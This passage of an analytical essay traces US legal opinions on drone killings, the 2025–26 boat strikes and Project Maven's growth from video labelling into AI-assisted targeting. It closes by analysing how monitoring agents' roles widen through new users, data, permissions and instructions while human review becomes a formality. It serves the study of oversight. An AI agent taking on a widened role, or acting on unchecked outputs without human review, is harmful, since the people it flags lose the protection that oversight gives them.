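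The use of *Hamdi* is open to a related objection. In that case the justices held that an American detainee must get a fair chance to dispute the government's claim that he was an enemy. It seems odd to infer from this that the government can kill an American without any hearing, since a missile strike, unlike detention, cannot be reversed. Barron replied in the February memorandum that the justices had exempted initial captures on the battlefield from the requirement, since soldiers cannot hold a hearing in the middle of a fight.

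That reply is unconvincing because officials did not come upon al-Aulaqi by surprise. Nineteen months passed between the February memorandum and his death, and a judge could have examined the evidence in secret during that time without delaying the strike. The memorandum may well have been right that he was a lawful target. The case for killing an active bomb plotter who cannot be arrested is strong, but it gives much less support to letting the executive branch alone decide that al-Aulaqi was one.

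Other critics reject the legal framework itself. The UN Charter allows self-defence "if an armed attack occurs", and the law professor Mary Ellen O'Connell argues that this rules out striking first. Philip Alston, then the UN's investigator of unlawful killings, wrote that outside armed conflict a drone killing "is almost never likely to be legal". Smith describes how the two camps repeated the same arguments for years. OLC's best answer to Alston was that the armed conflict had spread to Yemen with al-Qaeda. On that reasoning, though, the government can determine where the conflict exists by choosing whom to count as the enemy.

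### How presidents tightened and loosened the rules

The memoranda set out what the government could lawfully do, and the White House's *Presidential Policy Guidance*, which Obama signed on 22 May 2013, added limits as a matter of policy. The guidance applied outside areas of active hostilities, so it covered Yemen but not the war in Afghanistan. Officials needed "near certainty" that the target was present and that no non-combatant would be hurt. The law of war is less strict, because it allows an attack that will probably kill some civilians if the military gain is large enough. The guidance also required a continuing, imminent threat to Americans and a finding that capture was not feasible.

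The same document allowed exceptions to these standards. One section covered strikes on targets other than identified individuals, and another set out how to approve proposals that departed from the policy. Such exceptions are sensible in an emergency, but they meant that the "near certainty" standard applied by default and could be set aside.

Trump replaced the guidance with the White House's *Trump Admin Standards for Drone Strikes* (2017). The president would approve a plan for each country, and officials and commanders could choose targets within it without the White House vetting each one. They no longer had to show that every target posed an imminent threat.

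Biden's 2022 rules, the *Presidential Policy Memorandum Governing Direct Action Counterterrorism Operations*, kept the country plans but required the president to approve the name of each person an agency proposed to kill. That person had to be a continuing, imminent threat. Before firing, an agency needed near certainty that the target belonged to a group in the country plan and that no non-combatant would be injured or killed. A strike on anyone whose name the president had not approved, including a signature strike, needed a presidential exception, called a "variance". Agencies had to send a first report within 48 hours, including any possible civilian casualties.

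Even these rules left large gaps. They did not apply in areas of active hostilities, and the president decided which countries counted as such areas. A country plan could set out variances from the rules in advance. Agencies could also skip the approval process when acting in self-defence to protect Americans or foreign partners from an imminent attack.

In early 2025 the press reported that Trump's new administration had relaxed the limits again, giving commanders more freedom to order strikes and raids outside conventional battlefields. This was the fourth policy change in twelve years, and none of the four needed a vote in Congress.

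### The strikes on alleged drug boats

On 2 September 2025 American forces attacked a boat in the Caribbean and killed eleven people whom the administration described as drug traffickers. Until then, the Coast Guard had generally stopped such boats and arrested the crews. More strikes followed in the Caribbean and the eastern Pacific. By 30 September 2026 the strikes had killed 234 people, according to the ACLU's *Court Rejects Bulk of Trump Administration's Rationale* (2026).

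The administration told Congress in October 2025 that the United States was in an armed conflict with drug cartels. An OLC opinion supports the boat strikes, but the government has kept it secret. The War Powers Resolution gives a president 60 days to end "hostilities" that Congress has not authorised. Newspapers reported in November 2025 that OLC's head had told legislators this limit did not apply, because drones did most of the firing and the people in the boats could not endanger American forces.

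Techdirt's *Trump OLC On Boat Strikes* (2025) mocks this as the theory that killing people is more justified the less of a threat they pose. That isn't quite fair, because the advice concerned how long the president could act without Congress, not whether the killings were lawful. But the administration's positions were hard to reconcile, since it relied on an armed conflict to explain why its forces could kill traffickers without arresting them, while denying that the same campaign counted as hostilities. The absence of a pilot had made drone strikes politically easier since 2001, and it now also helped keep them outside Congress's control.

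The campaign has many critics with military or maritime backgrounds. In *America's War on Drug Smugglers at Sea Is Unlawful*, Chamberlin, Lusk and McNamara (2026) call it an unlawful expansion of military force into law enforcement. In *How to Choose Which Military Members to Hold Accountable*, Maurer (2026), a retired military lawyer, discusses whom a future administration should prosecute. Those involved risk prosecution because an OLC opinion protects them less if a later Justice Department rejects it. The campaign has also hit people who say they had nothing to do with drugs. The Maritime Executive's *Ecuadorian Fishermen Sue U.S. Government Over Drone Strike on Their Vessel* (2026) reports a suit by the crew of a fishing boat, at least two of whom were injured.

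On 30 September 2026 Judge Paul Engelmayer in New York gave the government two weeks to hand over the OLC opinion so that he could decide in private whether to release it. Klasfeld's *Judge orders Trump DOJ to produce boat strikes memo* (2026) reports that Engelmayer rejected two of the government's claims of privilege. He found strong evidence that the Pentagon had treated the opinion as its "effective law and policy", but had not yet decided whether it was protected as confidential advice to the president. ABC News' *US could be forced to release legal justification for boat strikes* (2026) noted that the administration had still not explained publicly how the strikes were legal. On 1 December, in *Congress Has the Authority to Stop Extrajudicial Killings at Sea* (2026), Bert, a retired Coast Guard admiral, urged Congress to end the strikes through the annual defence bill.

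### How one opinion became the starting point for the next

These documents mostly answered narrow questions. Barron limited his July 2010 analysis to one man in one country and wrote that he did "not address other cases or circumstances". The white paper then applied much the same reasoning to any American who was a senior operational leader of al-Qaeda or its associates. Kaufman points out that even the original advice seems to have had no end date, since the agencies could keep monitoring whether capture was feasible without going back to OLC.

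Barron had also started from earlier opinions. The July memorandum cites Parks's 1989 paper and the Clinton administration's view that killing someone who posed an imminent threat would be self-defence. Another source may have been a secret OLC memorandum of March 2002 on Executive Order 12333. Common Dreams (2015) describes the memorandum and a later copy with handwritten notes, and infers that an OLC lawyer reread it while working on the al-Aulaqi case. That inference is reasonable but unproven.

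Lawyers routinely build on precedent, but they can reuse a conclusion where the facts that supported it no longer hold. In 1994 OLC considered American help for countries that shot down civil aircraft suspected of carrying drugs. It accepted that a law against destroying civil aircraft applied to the government's own conduct, but made an exception for military personnel acting lawfully under the law of war. Barron cited that exception in 2010 to support a strike on al-Qaeda, against which Congress had authorised force. Congress has passed no such authorisation against drug cartels. If the boat-strike opinion relies on Barron's reasoning, it applies the idea of a war against a non-state group without the statute on which he based it. Nobody outside the government can check this while the opinion is secret.

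The influence of precedent can also be overstated. Casey decided what he wanted and then asked for "a legal way to do it". OLC had given its advice on al-Aulaqi orally before Barron wrote it down. Without the old opinions, officials who badly wanted a strike might have found another argument. Even so, an existing argument saves time and makes a new step look like a small one, as the Swedish government's appeals to its 1970s surveillance act did.

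The rules became stricter several times. Clinton's lawyers accepted in 1998 that the CIA's Afghan allies could kill bin Laden if they could not capture him, but the memorandum of December 1999 returned to capture. OLC withdrew its 2002 memorandum on interrogation in 2004, soon after the press published it. Obama and Biden both adopted stricter rules than they inherited. But the presidential rules limited how the government used its legal powers without narrowing the powers themselves. Biden's memorandum still cited the 2001 AUMF and the president's constitutional authority as the main legal basis for strikes. The broad legal position remained available when the next president loosened the policy.

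The clearest case of tightening comes from Casey's time. Woodward and Pincus (1988), in *1984 Order Gave CIA Latitude*, reported that Reagan signed a finding in November 1984 that "deemed" counterterrorism operations lawful if they were carried out in "good faith". One source called it a "license to kill". Reagan cancelled it in April 1985, a month after a car bomb in Beirut killed more than 80 people but missed its target, a Hezbollah leader. The bombers were Lebanese intelligence officers whom American officials had considered using under the finding. Reagan signed another finding with similar wording that August, after the hijacking of an American airliner. This time the congressional intelligence committees heard about it quickly and kept questioning the wording, and in May 1986 Reagan replaced the finding with one that omitted it.

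The tightening came after a disaster and after legislators had learned the exact words, and it lasted a long time. But the 1986 finding stayed in force, and it was apparently the document Tenet proposed to modify in September 2001 by adding the authority to use deadly force.

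## How Project Maven went from labelling video to selecting targets

The search for bin Laden and the signature strikes in Pakistan depended on people watching drone video for hours. By 2017 the Pentagon had far more video than its analysts could watch. Allen (2017) reported in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists that a team working round the clock could get through only a fraction of one drone's output. Most of the rest disappeared without anyone looking at it. Analysts spent much of their time on tedious work, counting cars or people on a screen and typing the totals into a spreadsheet.

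On 26 April 2017 Robert Work, the deputy secretary of defense, set up a team to deal with the backlog. Its first task, according to his Department of Defense memo *Establishment of an Algorithmic Warfare Cross-Functional Team (Project Maven)* (2017), was to automate part of the analysis of drone video for the campaign against the Islamic State. The team would start with computer vision, which is software that recognises objects in images. It would later extend similar technology to "other defense intelligence mission areas", but the memo does not use the word "targeting".

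AI experts had advised the Pentagon to start with a narrow, data-rich problem where lives weren't at stake and an occasional failure wouldn't be disastrous. Counting cars fitted that description, and Allen credited the Pentagon with choosing it. But the advice justified only that first use. People could tolerate the software's mistakes because little depended on them, which would no longer be true once somebody fired a missile because of a detection.

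Early descriptions of the project were modest. Breaking Defense (2017) said it was not "an AI with its finger on the launch button". Colonel Drew Cukor, the Marine intelligence officer who ran Maven day to day, said in July 2017 that AI "will not be selecting a target" in combat "any time soon". According to the Department of Defense's *Project Maven to Deploy Computer Algorithms to War Zone by Year's End*, Cukor first wanted software that could recognise 38 classes of object, and he hoped it would eventually let one analyst do the work of two or three.

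### From detecting objects to ordering strikes

Software of this kind learns from examples. Workers mark the vehicles, people and weapons in a large set of images, and a program called a neural network adjusts itself until its labels match theirs. It can then draw a box round similar objects in new footage. Maven's team needed more than 150,000 labelled images for its first training sets. The journalist Katrina Manson, whose book *Project Maven* came out in 2026, told The Wire China that military volunteers labelled some images inconsistently, and that some volunteers grew so frustrated that they scrawled expletives across the pictures.

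The team fielded its first algorithms in December 2017, in Iraq, Syria and Somalia. Manson told Hendrix (2026), in the interview *Project Maven and the Age of AI Warfare*, that the team chose Somalia because someone on it knew a commander there and a failure "wouldn't ruffle so many feathers". The software judged each frame of video separately, so its labels flickered on and off, and the special forces soon stopped using it. They became more interested when, during a raid, an algorithm spotted a person hiding in the bushes whom none of the human analysts had seen. Even so, *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare*, Kraus's (2026) review of Manson's book, notes that more than half of Maven's detections were wrong. Manson's later interviews with the people involved are better evidence than Allen's report of "strong praise" from users, which he wrote within weeks of the first deployment.

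In 2019, during the American raid in Syria on Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, the leader of the Islamic State, Maven's software detected a vehicle that human analysts had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack on it. Shabibi (2026), in *Maven's dawn*, describes the men inside as three farm labourers on their way home. Two died, and the third, Barakat, lost an arm. The US military rejected Barakat's claim and never released the results of a second review. The software had correctly detected a vehicle but could not identify the people inside. Maven was still officially an intelligence project, and the Army did not start testing it for targeting until the following year.

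The next two functions were combining data from many sources and displaying it on a shared map. Google was already supplying detection algorithms, and Cukor wanted it to build the display too, which Manson calls a "Google Earth for war". But in March 2018 the press revealed Google's part in Maven. According to C4ISRNET's *Targeting the future of the DoD’s controversial Project Maven initiative*, thousands of employees signed a petition against the contract and nearly a dozen resigned. Google's managers decided not to renew the contract when it expired in 2019, and published principles that ruled out work on weapons.

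Google's departure did not stop Maven. The military kept using its algorithms in Afghanistan until the contract ended, and a startup then maintained them until Apple bought the startup in early 2020 and halted the work. Cukor had gone to Palantir, a data-analysis company whose software he had used in Afghanistan. Its managers wanted to analyse data and were reluctant to build what they saw as a fancy interface, but Cukor persuaded them. Palantir competed with other organisations to build a prototype and largely won, and its prototype became the Maven Smart System.

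Before the Maven Smart System, drone video, radar images and intercepted phone calls reached analysts in different formats on different machines, and sometimes on paper. Cukor said people spent 97% of their time assembling the data and 3% analysing it. The system converts the sources into layers on a single map, where users can also see their own forces. By 2024 the version at Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, drew on 179 sources, according to CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*. Cukor commissioned the prototypes, but it's unclear whether anyone above him formally approved the change from labelling video to building a common map.

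A map of enemy positions is useful to both analysts and gunners. The Army first assigned a military intelligence brigade to work with Maven, but Cukor was more interested in connecting intelligence to operations. He found allies in the 18th Airborne Corps, a rapid-deployment force, including its commander, General Erik Kurilla, and Colonel Joe O'Callaghan, an artillery officer. *Building the Tech Coalition* (Probasco, 2024) describes the Scarlet Dragon exercises in which they developed the system. Soldiers practised finding targets, choosing among them, assigning them to a unit and firing live rounds at practice targets. The software changed every 90 days. Kurilla judged progress by how efficient the targeting was, which left the developers free to change direction. If one decision turned Maven from an intelligence tool into a targeting tool, it was probably Kurilla's decision to support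 these exercises, which began in 2020.

The system then gained the ability to rank strike options. In public demonstrations, a user clicks on a target the software has detected, and the software lists nearby aircraft and other weapons and compares their distance, time to strike and fuel needs. The user picks one, orders the strike from the same screen and watches the result through a drone or satellite feed. Probasco describes the order as a request that goes up the chain of command for approval. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, said in March 2026 that this work had previously taken "about eight or nine systems". The software, which once helped find and identify targets, now supports every step of the kill chain. Nobody has said publicly who approved the last two functions for use in combat.

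### From Ukraine to a permanent programme

The system's first big test came in Ukraine in 2022. The 18th Airborne Corps used it to find Russian forces and passed their approximate locations to the Ukrainians as "points of interest", a name that avoided implying that the United States was choosing targets. The corps sent 70 on some days and 267 on one day. General Chris Donahue, who had taken over the corps from Kurilla, later agreed wholeheartedly that Maven was a weapons system.

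In February 2024 the United States struck more than 85 targets in Iraq and Syria, and Central Command's chief technology officer, Schuyler Moore, told Bloomberg that Maven had helped identify them. Airwars' *The first civilian confirmed killed in an AI-assisted strike?* (2026) calls Moore's statement the US military's first public statement of its kind about individual strikes. It came nearly seven years after Work's memo, when the system already had users in much of the military and the public could no longer debate whether to build it.

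On 9 March 2026 Steve Feinberg, the deputy secretary of defense, ordered that Maven become a "program of record" by the end of September, which would make it a permanent programme with its own place in the budget. He also gave all of it to the Pentagon's Chief Digital and AI Office, which had shared it with an intelligence agency since 2022. Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon to Push AI Battlefield Integration With Focus on Maven* (2026) reports that every regional command was already using it. DefenseScoop (2026), which obtained the memo, quotes Feinberg as promising "rigorous testing and evaluation standards" and "clear lines of accountability". Both are reasonable aims, but it's odd to promise them for a system that was already helping to choose targets in a war. The Pentagon had also cut the staff who might deliver them. Tom's Hardware cites a Brennan Center for Justice finding that Defense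 Secretary Pete Hegseth had halved the staff of the weapons-testing office and closed a centre for protecting civilians.

Maven's role is still widening. In 2017 officials played down any connection with targeting, but in 2025 Vice Admiral Frank Whitworth, whose agency then ran part of Maven, said, "We want to use it for everything, not just targeting." Croxton (2026) reports in *Maven is becoming the Pentagon’s everything app* that the system has replaced "six, eight, ten" other systems for analysing data. Language models and agents now run inside it too.

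### Whether the founders planned it

Manson found that for several years nobody used the word "targeting", even internally, but that the founders she interviewed "always had that in mind". They avoided the word because AI targeting was controversial and largely untested, and because it would have taken an intelligence project into the territory of operations officers. The founders didn't want to lose a bureaucratic fight before they had anything to show. In public, people said Maven had nothing to do with targeting.

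Work's account to Manson is the strongest evidence of a plan, because he signed the memo. He said he had always seen AI as a step towards autonomy. One form of autonomy, which he called "autonomy at rest", was a digital system that would find targets and act as mission control. That is close to a description of the Maven Smart System, but Work gave this account years later, after the project had succeeded, and hindsight may have shaped his memory of what he intended.

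Evidence from before the first deployment would be more reliable. Cukor had written two draft papers on connecting intelligence and operations before the project began, and he wanted the map from Google while officials were still talking about labelling video, so his ambitions went well beyond counting cars. But neither the papers nor the map is evidence of a hidden plan to choose targets, because both had other possible uses. A map of the battlefield also helps a patrol avoid an ambush, for example.

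The lack of a written plan for targeting doesn't prove much about whether Maven's founders intended it, because they were avoiding the word. An unwritten plan leaves much the same documents as an unplanned change. The two differ in what the people in charge would have said if asked under oath and, judging by what they told Manson, they would have said that targeting was the goal.

The founders seem to have had a rough goal from the start, but the way they reached it looks much more like drift and improvisation. The system gained functions in small steps, each relying on the one before, and a detection contributed to a strike before the Army had tested the software for that purpose. Many potential users were reluctant. For years the project couldn't persuade Indo-Pacific Command to adopt the system, although competition with China was a main reason for the project. Russia's invasion of Ukraine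 did more to spread the system than any decision in the Pentagon.

Some outsiders recognised that Maven's software could be used for targeting. Allen wrote in December 2017 that drone footage could also show whether someone was taking part in hostilities and might therefore be a lawful target. C4ISRNET pointed out in 2018 that software for analysing video of the Islamic State would be identical to software for the surveillance that supports targeted killing. Captain Sean Heritage, a Pentagon technology official, defended Maven as "focused on minimizing collateral damage on the battlefield", which a system can do only if it has some influence on attacks. Google's employees had correctly guessed where the project was heading, but while officials denied it, people argued about whether the employees were right rather than whether AI should help choose targets. General Jumper, by contrast, had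 written in 2000 that the old idea of the Predator "no longer applies".

### Accuracy and speed

Maven's algorithms performed badly in conditions they had not been trained on. Once they were good enough for the desert, the military tried them in the Philippines, where the background was mostly green and the objects were different, and accuracy fell to 30% or lower. In Ukraine it fell to between 10% and 30%. The algorithms could not recognise tanks in snow, or tell an intact tank from one with its turret blown off. Accuracy rose again after the team collected new satellite pictures of Russian tanks and had the suppliers retrain the algorithms, but this took time. Airwars reports that accuracy can drop below 30% even in deserts such as western Iraq, where the weather can change the landscape abruptly.

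These percentages are hard to interpret because they don't separate objects the software missed from objects it wrongly reported, and the second kind of error is much more dangerous if somebody fires. Maven's team also struggled to say whether the algorithms were better or worse than people, because nobody had measured how accurate people were. An algorithm can search an area too large for any team of analysts, so even a poor one may find things they would never have seen. That is a good reason to use it to suggest where to look, but a much weaker reason to let it choose targets.

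The best-known figure for Maven's speed comes from Probasco. In the Scarlet Dragon exercises, a targeting cell of about 20 people matched the performance of the cell used in the 2003 invasion of Iraq, which had more than 2,000 staff and was reputed to be the most efficient in American history. The saving in staff is large, but the comparison favours Maven because its cell worked in an exercise with practice targets. Probasco also does not report how often either cell chose the wrong target.

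Maven had about 50,000 users in January 2026 and more than 100,000 by September, according to a senior Pentagon official quoted in *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* (Harper, 2026). Training has struggled to keep up. In the U.S. Army's *Army's Combined Arms Command to integrate Maven C2 smart system into training*, the official in charge of the training plan says that Maven "is being fielded so fast" that courses must follow as quickly as possible. The standard operator course will last eight hours.

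Most of that growth came during the war with Iran. The United States used the system to help strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, ten times what was possible before, according to CSIS. Stanley put the total at 13,000 targets in 38 days, an average of about 340 a day. Manson cautions that AI may not be the reason for the pace. The military had presumably listed many Iranian targets long before the war, and it also needed enough aircraft and missiles to hit them.

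### Whether people still decide

The Pentagon says that people make the decision to strike and commanders remain responsible for it. Stanley argues that AI helps military leaders make better decisions, faster. The best support for this claim is Cukor's estimate that analysts spent 97% of their time gathering data. If it is right, software can make the whole process many times faster without reducing the time anyone spends thinking. CSIS accepts this argument, writing that the system can speed up decisions "without sacrificing analytical rigor or judgment quality".

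Better information could also prevent mistakes. In August 2021 an American drone strike in Kabul, in which Maven played no part, killed ten civilians. A member of Maven's team later wrote that the victims would have been alive if resistance to the project had not delayed the use of AI on drone cameras. Nobody can test that claim, but analysts miss things, and software that spots a child in a courtyard could stop a strike.

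But an organisation can use the time it saves to check each target more carefully or to strike more targets. The Iran figures suggest that the Pentagon struck many more. Army leaders hoped to reach 1,000 decisions an hour about which targets to choose or dismiss, and Whitworth said in 2025 that the system could do it. If a cell of 20 people shared those decisions equally, each person would have an average of 72 seconds per decision, though some would need only a glance and others much longer.

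People's part in the process has also shrunk. When Manson watched developers working on the system in 2023 and 2024, their decision cycle involved a person at six points. Computers were replacing people at three of them, and at one a person was becoming a supervisor. One officer described approving the software's conclusions in quick succession: "Accept. Accept. Accept." Officials often promise a "human in the loop", but Pentagon policy requires "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", which could mean much less than approving every target. Whitworth planned for Maven to start sending commanders "100 percent machine-generated" intelligence by June 2026, so a commander may still make the final decision, but based on a report that nobody has checked.

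Some officials argue that the system will make it easier to hold people to account because it tags every piece of data, so investigators can trace what happened. The first known test of this claim came after one of the February 2024 strikes killed Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi, a 20-year-old student in Iraq. The military accepted that it had killed a civilian. When Airwars and The Independent asked about AI, a spokesperson first said there was "no indication" that it had played a part, then that the military had "no way of knowing" whether this was one of the strikes Moore had described. The records may exist, but the investigators had apparently not looked for them.

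Shabibi's analysis of Somalia found that civilian harm increased after Maven arrived and found no evidence that the system had reduced it. This doesn't show that Maven caused the increase, since the number of strikes that used its algorithms is still classified and the Trump administration loosened the rules for drone strikes in the same year. The promise that AI would save lives was part of the case for Maven from early on, but the Pentagon has not published evidence that would confirm it.

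### The strike on the school in Minab

Early in the Iran war, an American missile hit a primary school in Minab. Turse (2026), in *Pentagon Report*, wrote on 11 March that the Pentagon had initially attributed the strike to a "targeting error" and that at least 175 people had died. Later counts differ. Σγούρδου (2026), relaying a CNN investigation for the Greek edition of HuffPost, reports that 168 schoolgirls died, while a United Nations mission counted 157 deaths and found grounds to believe the strike was a war crime.

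The CNN investigation found that military personnel had ignored warnings about old information in the target database. Bloomberg reported that Maven had recommended the site as a target, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). David Petraeus, a retired general, said in October that AI had helped with the targeting but that he believed a person had made the final decision. Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, according to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (September 2026).

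All of these statements could be true. If the database wrongly listed the school as a military site, software working as intended could have recommended it as a target. An officer who checked the recommendation against the same database would have found the same error. Palantir could then fairly deny a fault in its software, and the Pentagon could fairly say that a person had made the decision, although neither the software nor the person had detected the mistake.

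Old data could have caused the same strike without any AI, since people also relied on target lists before Maven. The system may have made the error harder to catch if officers trusted a recommendation that seemed to draw on many sources, or if they had no time in the first days to look at a recent picture of the building. Investigators would need to know what the screen showed, how long the officer looked at it and who had received the warnings to find out. According to Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (November 2026), the Pentagon had not released its findings by 26 November.

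## How the role of a monitoring or analysis agent widens

An out-of-date entry in a target database does little harm while analysts only read it. The entry for the school in Minab seems to have become deadly because people were using the database to decide where to fire. Likewise, an error rate that is acceptable when an AI agent monitors or analyses can be far too high for the next job someone gives the agent.

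### A coastguard with invented numbers

Suppose a coastguard has an agent that watches 100,000 vessels and flags any that move like smugglers. Fifty of the vessels are smuggling. The agent flags 95% of the smugglers, but it also flags 1% of the honest vessels. All these numbers are invented.

On average it flags 0.95 × 50 = 47.5 smugglers and 0.01 × 99,950 = 999.5 honest vessels, for a total of about 1,047 alerts. Only about 4.5% of those alerts are correct. Even with a false-alarm rate of 1%, false alarms far outnumber correct ones because there are about 2,000 honest vessels for every smuggler.

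That may be good enough for sending a patrol to look. The patrol would find a smuggler on about one visit in 22, compared with one in 2,000 if it picked vessels at random, and an honest crew would lose about an hour. If the coastguard fired on the flagged vessels, it would hit 21 honest boats for every smuggler. The agent and its test results would be the same in both cases. Its false-alarm rate would have to fall to about 0.05% for even half of its alerts to be right.

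There are five separate ways in which this agent's role could widen.

| What changes | In the coastguard example | Record it leaves | Who could notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| New users act on the same output | The navy starts reading the alerts | A new account or sharing setting, then entries in the access log | The coastguard, if somebody reads the log |
| The agent gets more data | It can also read crew members' phone records | A new data connection | Whoever holds the phone records |
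| The agent gets permission to act | It can order a port to hold a vessel | A changed permission, then a log of actions | The administrator and the crews it holds up |
| Its instructions or goal change | It looks for migrants as well as smugglers | An edited instruction or watchlist, if the software keeps old versions | Anyone able to compare the versions with the stated purpose |
| Human review becomes a formality | Officers approve every alert within seconds | Perhaps only the times of the approvals | A supervisor who checks how often officers disagree |

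Arming the Predator required stronger wings and a stock of missiles, but none of these changes requires either. The coastguard could make the first four in an afternoon, and the fifth can happen without anyone deciding on it.

### New users: licence-plate readers and immigration enforcement

Roadside cameras are the best-documented recent case of a monitoring tool gaining new users. Flock Safety sells cameras that photograph passing cars, and software that reads the license plates and stores them in a database for police to search. Each police department controls its own cameras and can share their data with particular agencies, statewide or nationwide. Departments mostly describe the system as a tool against crimes such as burglary, but by 2025 the US Border Patrol was searching it too.

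*Leaving the Door Wide Open* (University of Washington Center for Human Rights, 2025) uses public records to trace these searches in Washington, a state that bars local police from spending their resources on civil immigration enforcement. At least eight agencies appeared to have enabled direct sharing with the Border Patrol. At least ten other departments had not explicitly authorised it, but their logs showed Border Patrol searches anyway, some with "immigration" as the stated reason. The report could not establish how this second group became searchable, but one possibility is National Lookup, a feature that a department turns on by ticking a single box.

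The next day, Flock Safety complained of "many mischaracterizations and factual errors" in its *Statement in Response to Recent Reports* (2025) and said the researchers had never asked it for information. But two months earlier the company had admitted that it "communicated poorly" about a pilot programme giving federal border agents access, so the departments' confusion is easy to believe.

Flock gives each department a monthly log of searches by outside agencies, listing each search's user, agency, time and stated reason, but few departments seem to have read it. Sedro-Woolley told the researchers that it had never run the report, and five other cities refused to release theirs partly because their own staff had not reviewed them. According to Government Technology, police officials in Renton, Auburn and Lakewood learned of the Border Patrol's access from the university. Auburn and Lakewood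 were among the eight agencies that had apparently enabled direct sharing, yet the officials responsible for the system did not know what the setting allowed.

Even a careful reader of the logs would have missed some of the new users. Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), the agency that arrests and deports people, cannot get its own contract with Flock. But the Washington Examiner's *How Flock cameras help lead ICE to illegal immigrants* (2026) explains that ICE can get the data through local police, with whom it has cooperative agreements in more than 2,300 jurisdictions. When a local officer runs a search as a favour for ICE, the log records an ordinary search by an authorised user. The only clue is the reason the officer types in, and S.T.O.P., a New York anti-surveillance group, found that some officers there had given vague reasons or none.

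Police in Mountain View, California, designed their plate-reader programme to prohibit sharing outside the state. But according to the City of Mountain View's *City statement on Flock Safety Automated License Plate Reader System* (2026), the supplier, Flock, turned on nationwide searching for the city's first camera without the department's knowledge, and federal agencies used it from August to November 2024. Flock kept no records for those months, so nobody can tell whether the searches produced any plate data. The city's list of those agencies includes a firearms bureau and two air force bases, but not ICE or the Border Patrol. A separate statewide setting opened 29 of the city's 30 cameras to California agencies that the police had not approved, until the department turned it off on 5 January 2026.

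The department audited the system regularly, but its chief told the Mountain View Voice that the audits had largely looked at searches by its own officers (*Amid immigration crackdown, Mountain View discovers unauthorized access to license plate data*, 2026). The department found the problem during a deeper review, which the newspaper's request for public records had partly prompted. In August 2026 Flock introduced new auditing and accountability controls (Duffy, *Flock rolls out new police auditing and accountability controls following surveillance concerns*, 2026).

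A searchable national network is a large part of what Flock sells, so this use may have been foreseeable. Kornweitz would say that such a system was built to be repurposed. Even so, a department that had banned outside sharing had not accepted this use. In Mountain View, the ban was written into the programme's design, but it stopped working when the supplier changed a setting.

Maven is gaining users too. Its managers are extending it to the National Guard Bureau, according to Harper, and in October 2026 the Marine Corps opened it to every command in the service (Terrill, 2026, *US Marine Corps makes Maven available service-wide*). Most of the new users may do harmless work with it. But an agent's alerts can be much less reliable for a new user even if the software performs as before. Suppose a second coastguard borrows the agent from the first, and only five of the 100,000 vessels it monitors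 are smuggling. It would still get about 1,000 false alarms but fewer than five correct alerts, so less than 0.5% of its alerts would be right.

### More data and new instructions

Croxton reports that Maven's planners are also adding data on logistics, the readiness of forces, supply chains and budgets. A commander who can see how many missiles are left will probably make better plans. The risk comes from combining sources. A single license plate reading shows that a car passed a camera, but months of readings can reveal where the driver lives, worships and sees a doctor. The cameras don't have to change for this to happen, and each new source may look minor to the person who approves it.

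Whoever holds the data is often best placed to notice that an agent's role is widening, because they can ask what the data is for before handing it over. In January 2026, an AI strategy memo from the Department of War (2026), as the Trump administration calls the Department of Defense, made it harder for staff to refuse such requests. The memo let the department's Chief Digital and AI Office order the release of any departmental data to cleared users with a "valid purpose". Anyone who refuses a request from that office must justify the refusal within seven days to a senior official, who can overrule it.

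The Pentagon has a reasonable case for this. Maven's founders complained for years that useful information sat in separate systems, and some refusals to share it were surely just territorial. The memo also requires each part of the department to keep catalogues of its data, which an inspector could use to find out what an agent can reach. But anyone who refuses access now has to give reasons, and a vague worry about how an agent's role might change is hard to defend in a week.

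Changing an agent's instructions can be easier still. Flock's cameras, for example, compare every plate with "hotlists" of wanted vehicles, and EFF's *Are Your Local Police Using Flock Safety ALPRs to Scan for Immigrants?* (2026) describes a drop-down menu in which a department chooses among lists distributed by the FBI. One covers stolen vehicles, another covers missing people, and a third, "Immigration Violator", contains only entries made by ICE. If a department selects the third list, officers get an alert whenever a vehicle on it passes a camera, and they can call ICE or stop the car themselves.

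The police in Sparks, Nevada, list immigration enforcement as a prohibited use on their public website, but records obtained by EFF, a digital-rights group, show that they use the FBI's immigration list. Residents could see the policy but not which lists the police used, so they could not spot the contradiction. Many departments disclose that they use the FBI's lists without saying which ones. EFF had to file records requests to find out, and 13 agencies had answered when it published.

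An AI agent takes instructions in ordinary language, so a change in its role may be hard to recognise even in plain view. "Flag vessels that may be smuggling" and "flag vessels that we should stop" look similar, but the second asks the agent to judge what the coastguard ought to do, and an officer may read its answer as a recommendation. Replacing the model can also change the effect of an instruction that nobody has edited. The January memo calls for the newest commercial models to be in use within 30 days of their public release, which keeps the Pentagon's tools up to date but leaves little time to repeat the tests that justified an agent's current role.

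### Permission to act: security software and Agent Network

Computer security tools went from raising alerts to acting automatically long before AI agents. An intrusion detection system watches a network and warns staff about suspicious traffic, while an intrusion prevention system can also block it. In their 2007 *Guide to Intrusion Detection and Prevention Systems* for the US standards agency NIST, Karen Scarfone and Peter Mell noted that administrators can usually turn off a product's prevention features and use it for detection alone, so the same product could fill either role depending on its settings.

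A supplier can also change the default setting. In January 2021 Microsoft announced that it would do so for customers who had signed up for preview features of Defender for Endpoint, its security software for company computers. The software had asked an administrator to approve each fix, but under the new default it would deal with threats automatically. Microsoft argued that customers who already used full automation were removing 40% more of the malware that the software identified with high confidence. Customers could change the setting back.

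This widening was probably a good idea. Malicious software can spread through a company in minutes, too fast for anyone to approve each step. Staff can usually restore a file that the security software removed by mistake, and they hear about mistakes quickly because an employee whose program stops working will call the help desk. A missile strike does not meet these conditions. Barakat, the farm labourer who lost an arm in the Baghdadi raid, complained, but the US military rejected his claim.

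Maven now has the components for a similar change. CSIS describes three tools built on large language models. Maven Threads helps users analyse documents they upload, Maven Agent Studio provides assistants that can access an organisation's information and tools, and Maven Logic lets people build new functions without writing code. In a demonstration published in March 2026, Palantir loaded detections from a drone's sensors into an agent, which recommended next steps. An anonymous official told Manson that language models made targeting five times faster, on top of a tenfold gain from computer vision. Users can order a strike from the same interface, so an agent that recommends one may need only a few more permissions to request it. No public source shows that any agent in Maven has those permissions.

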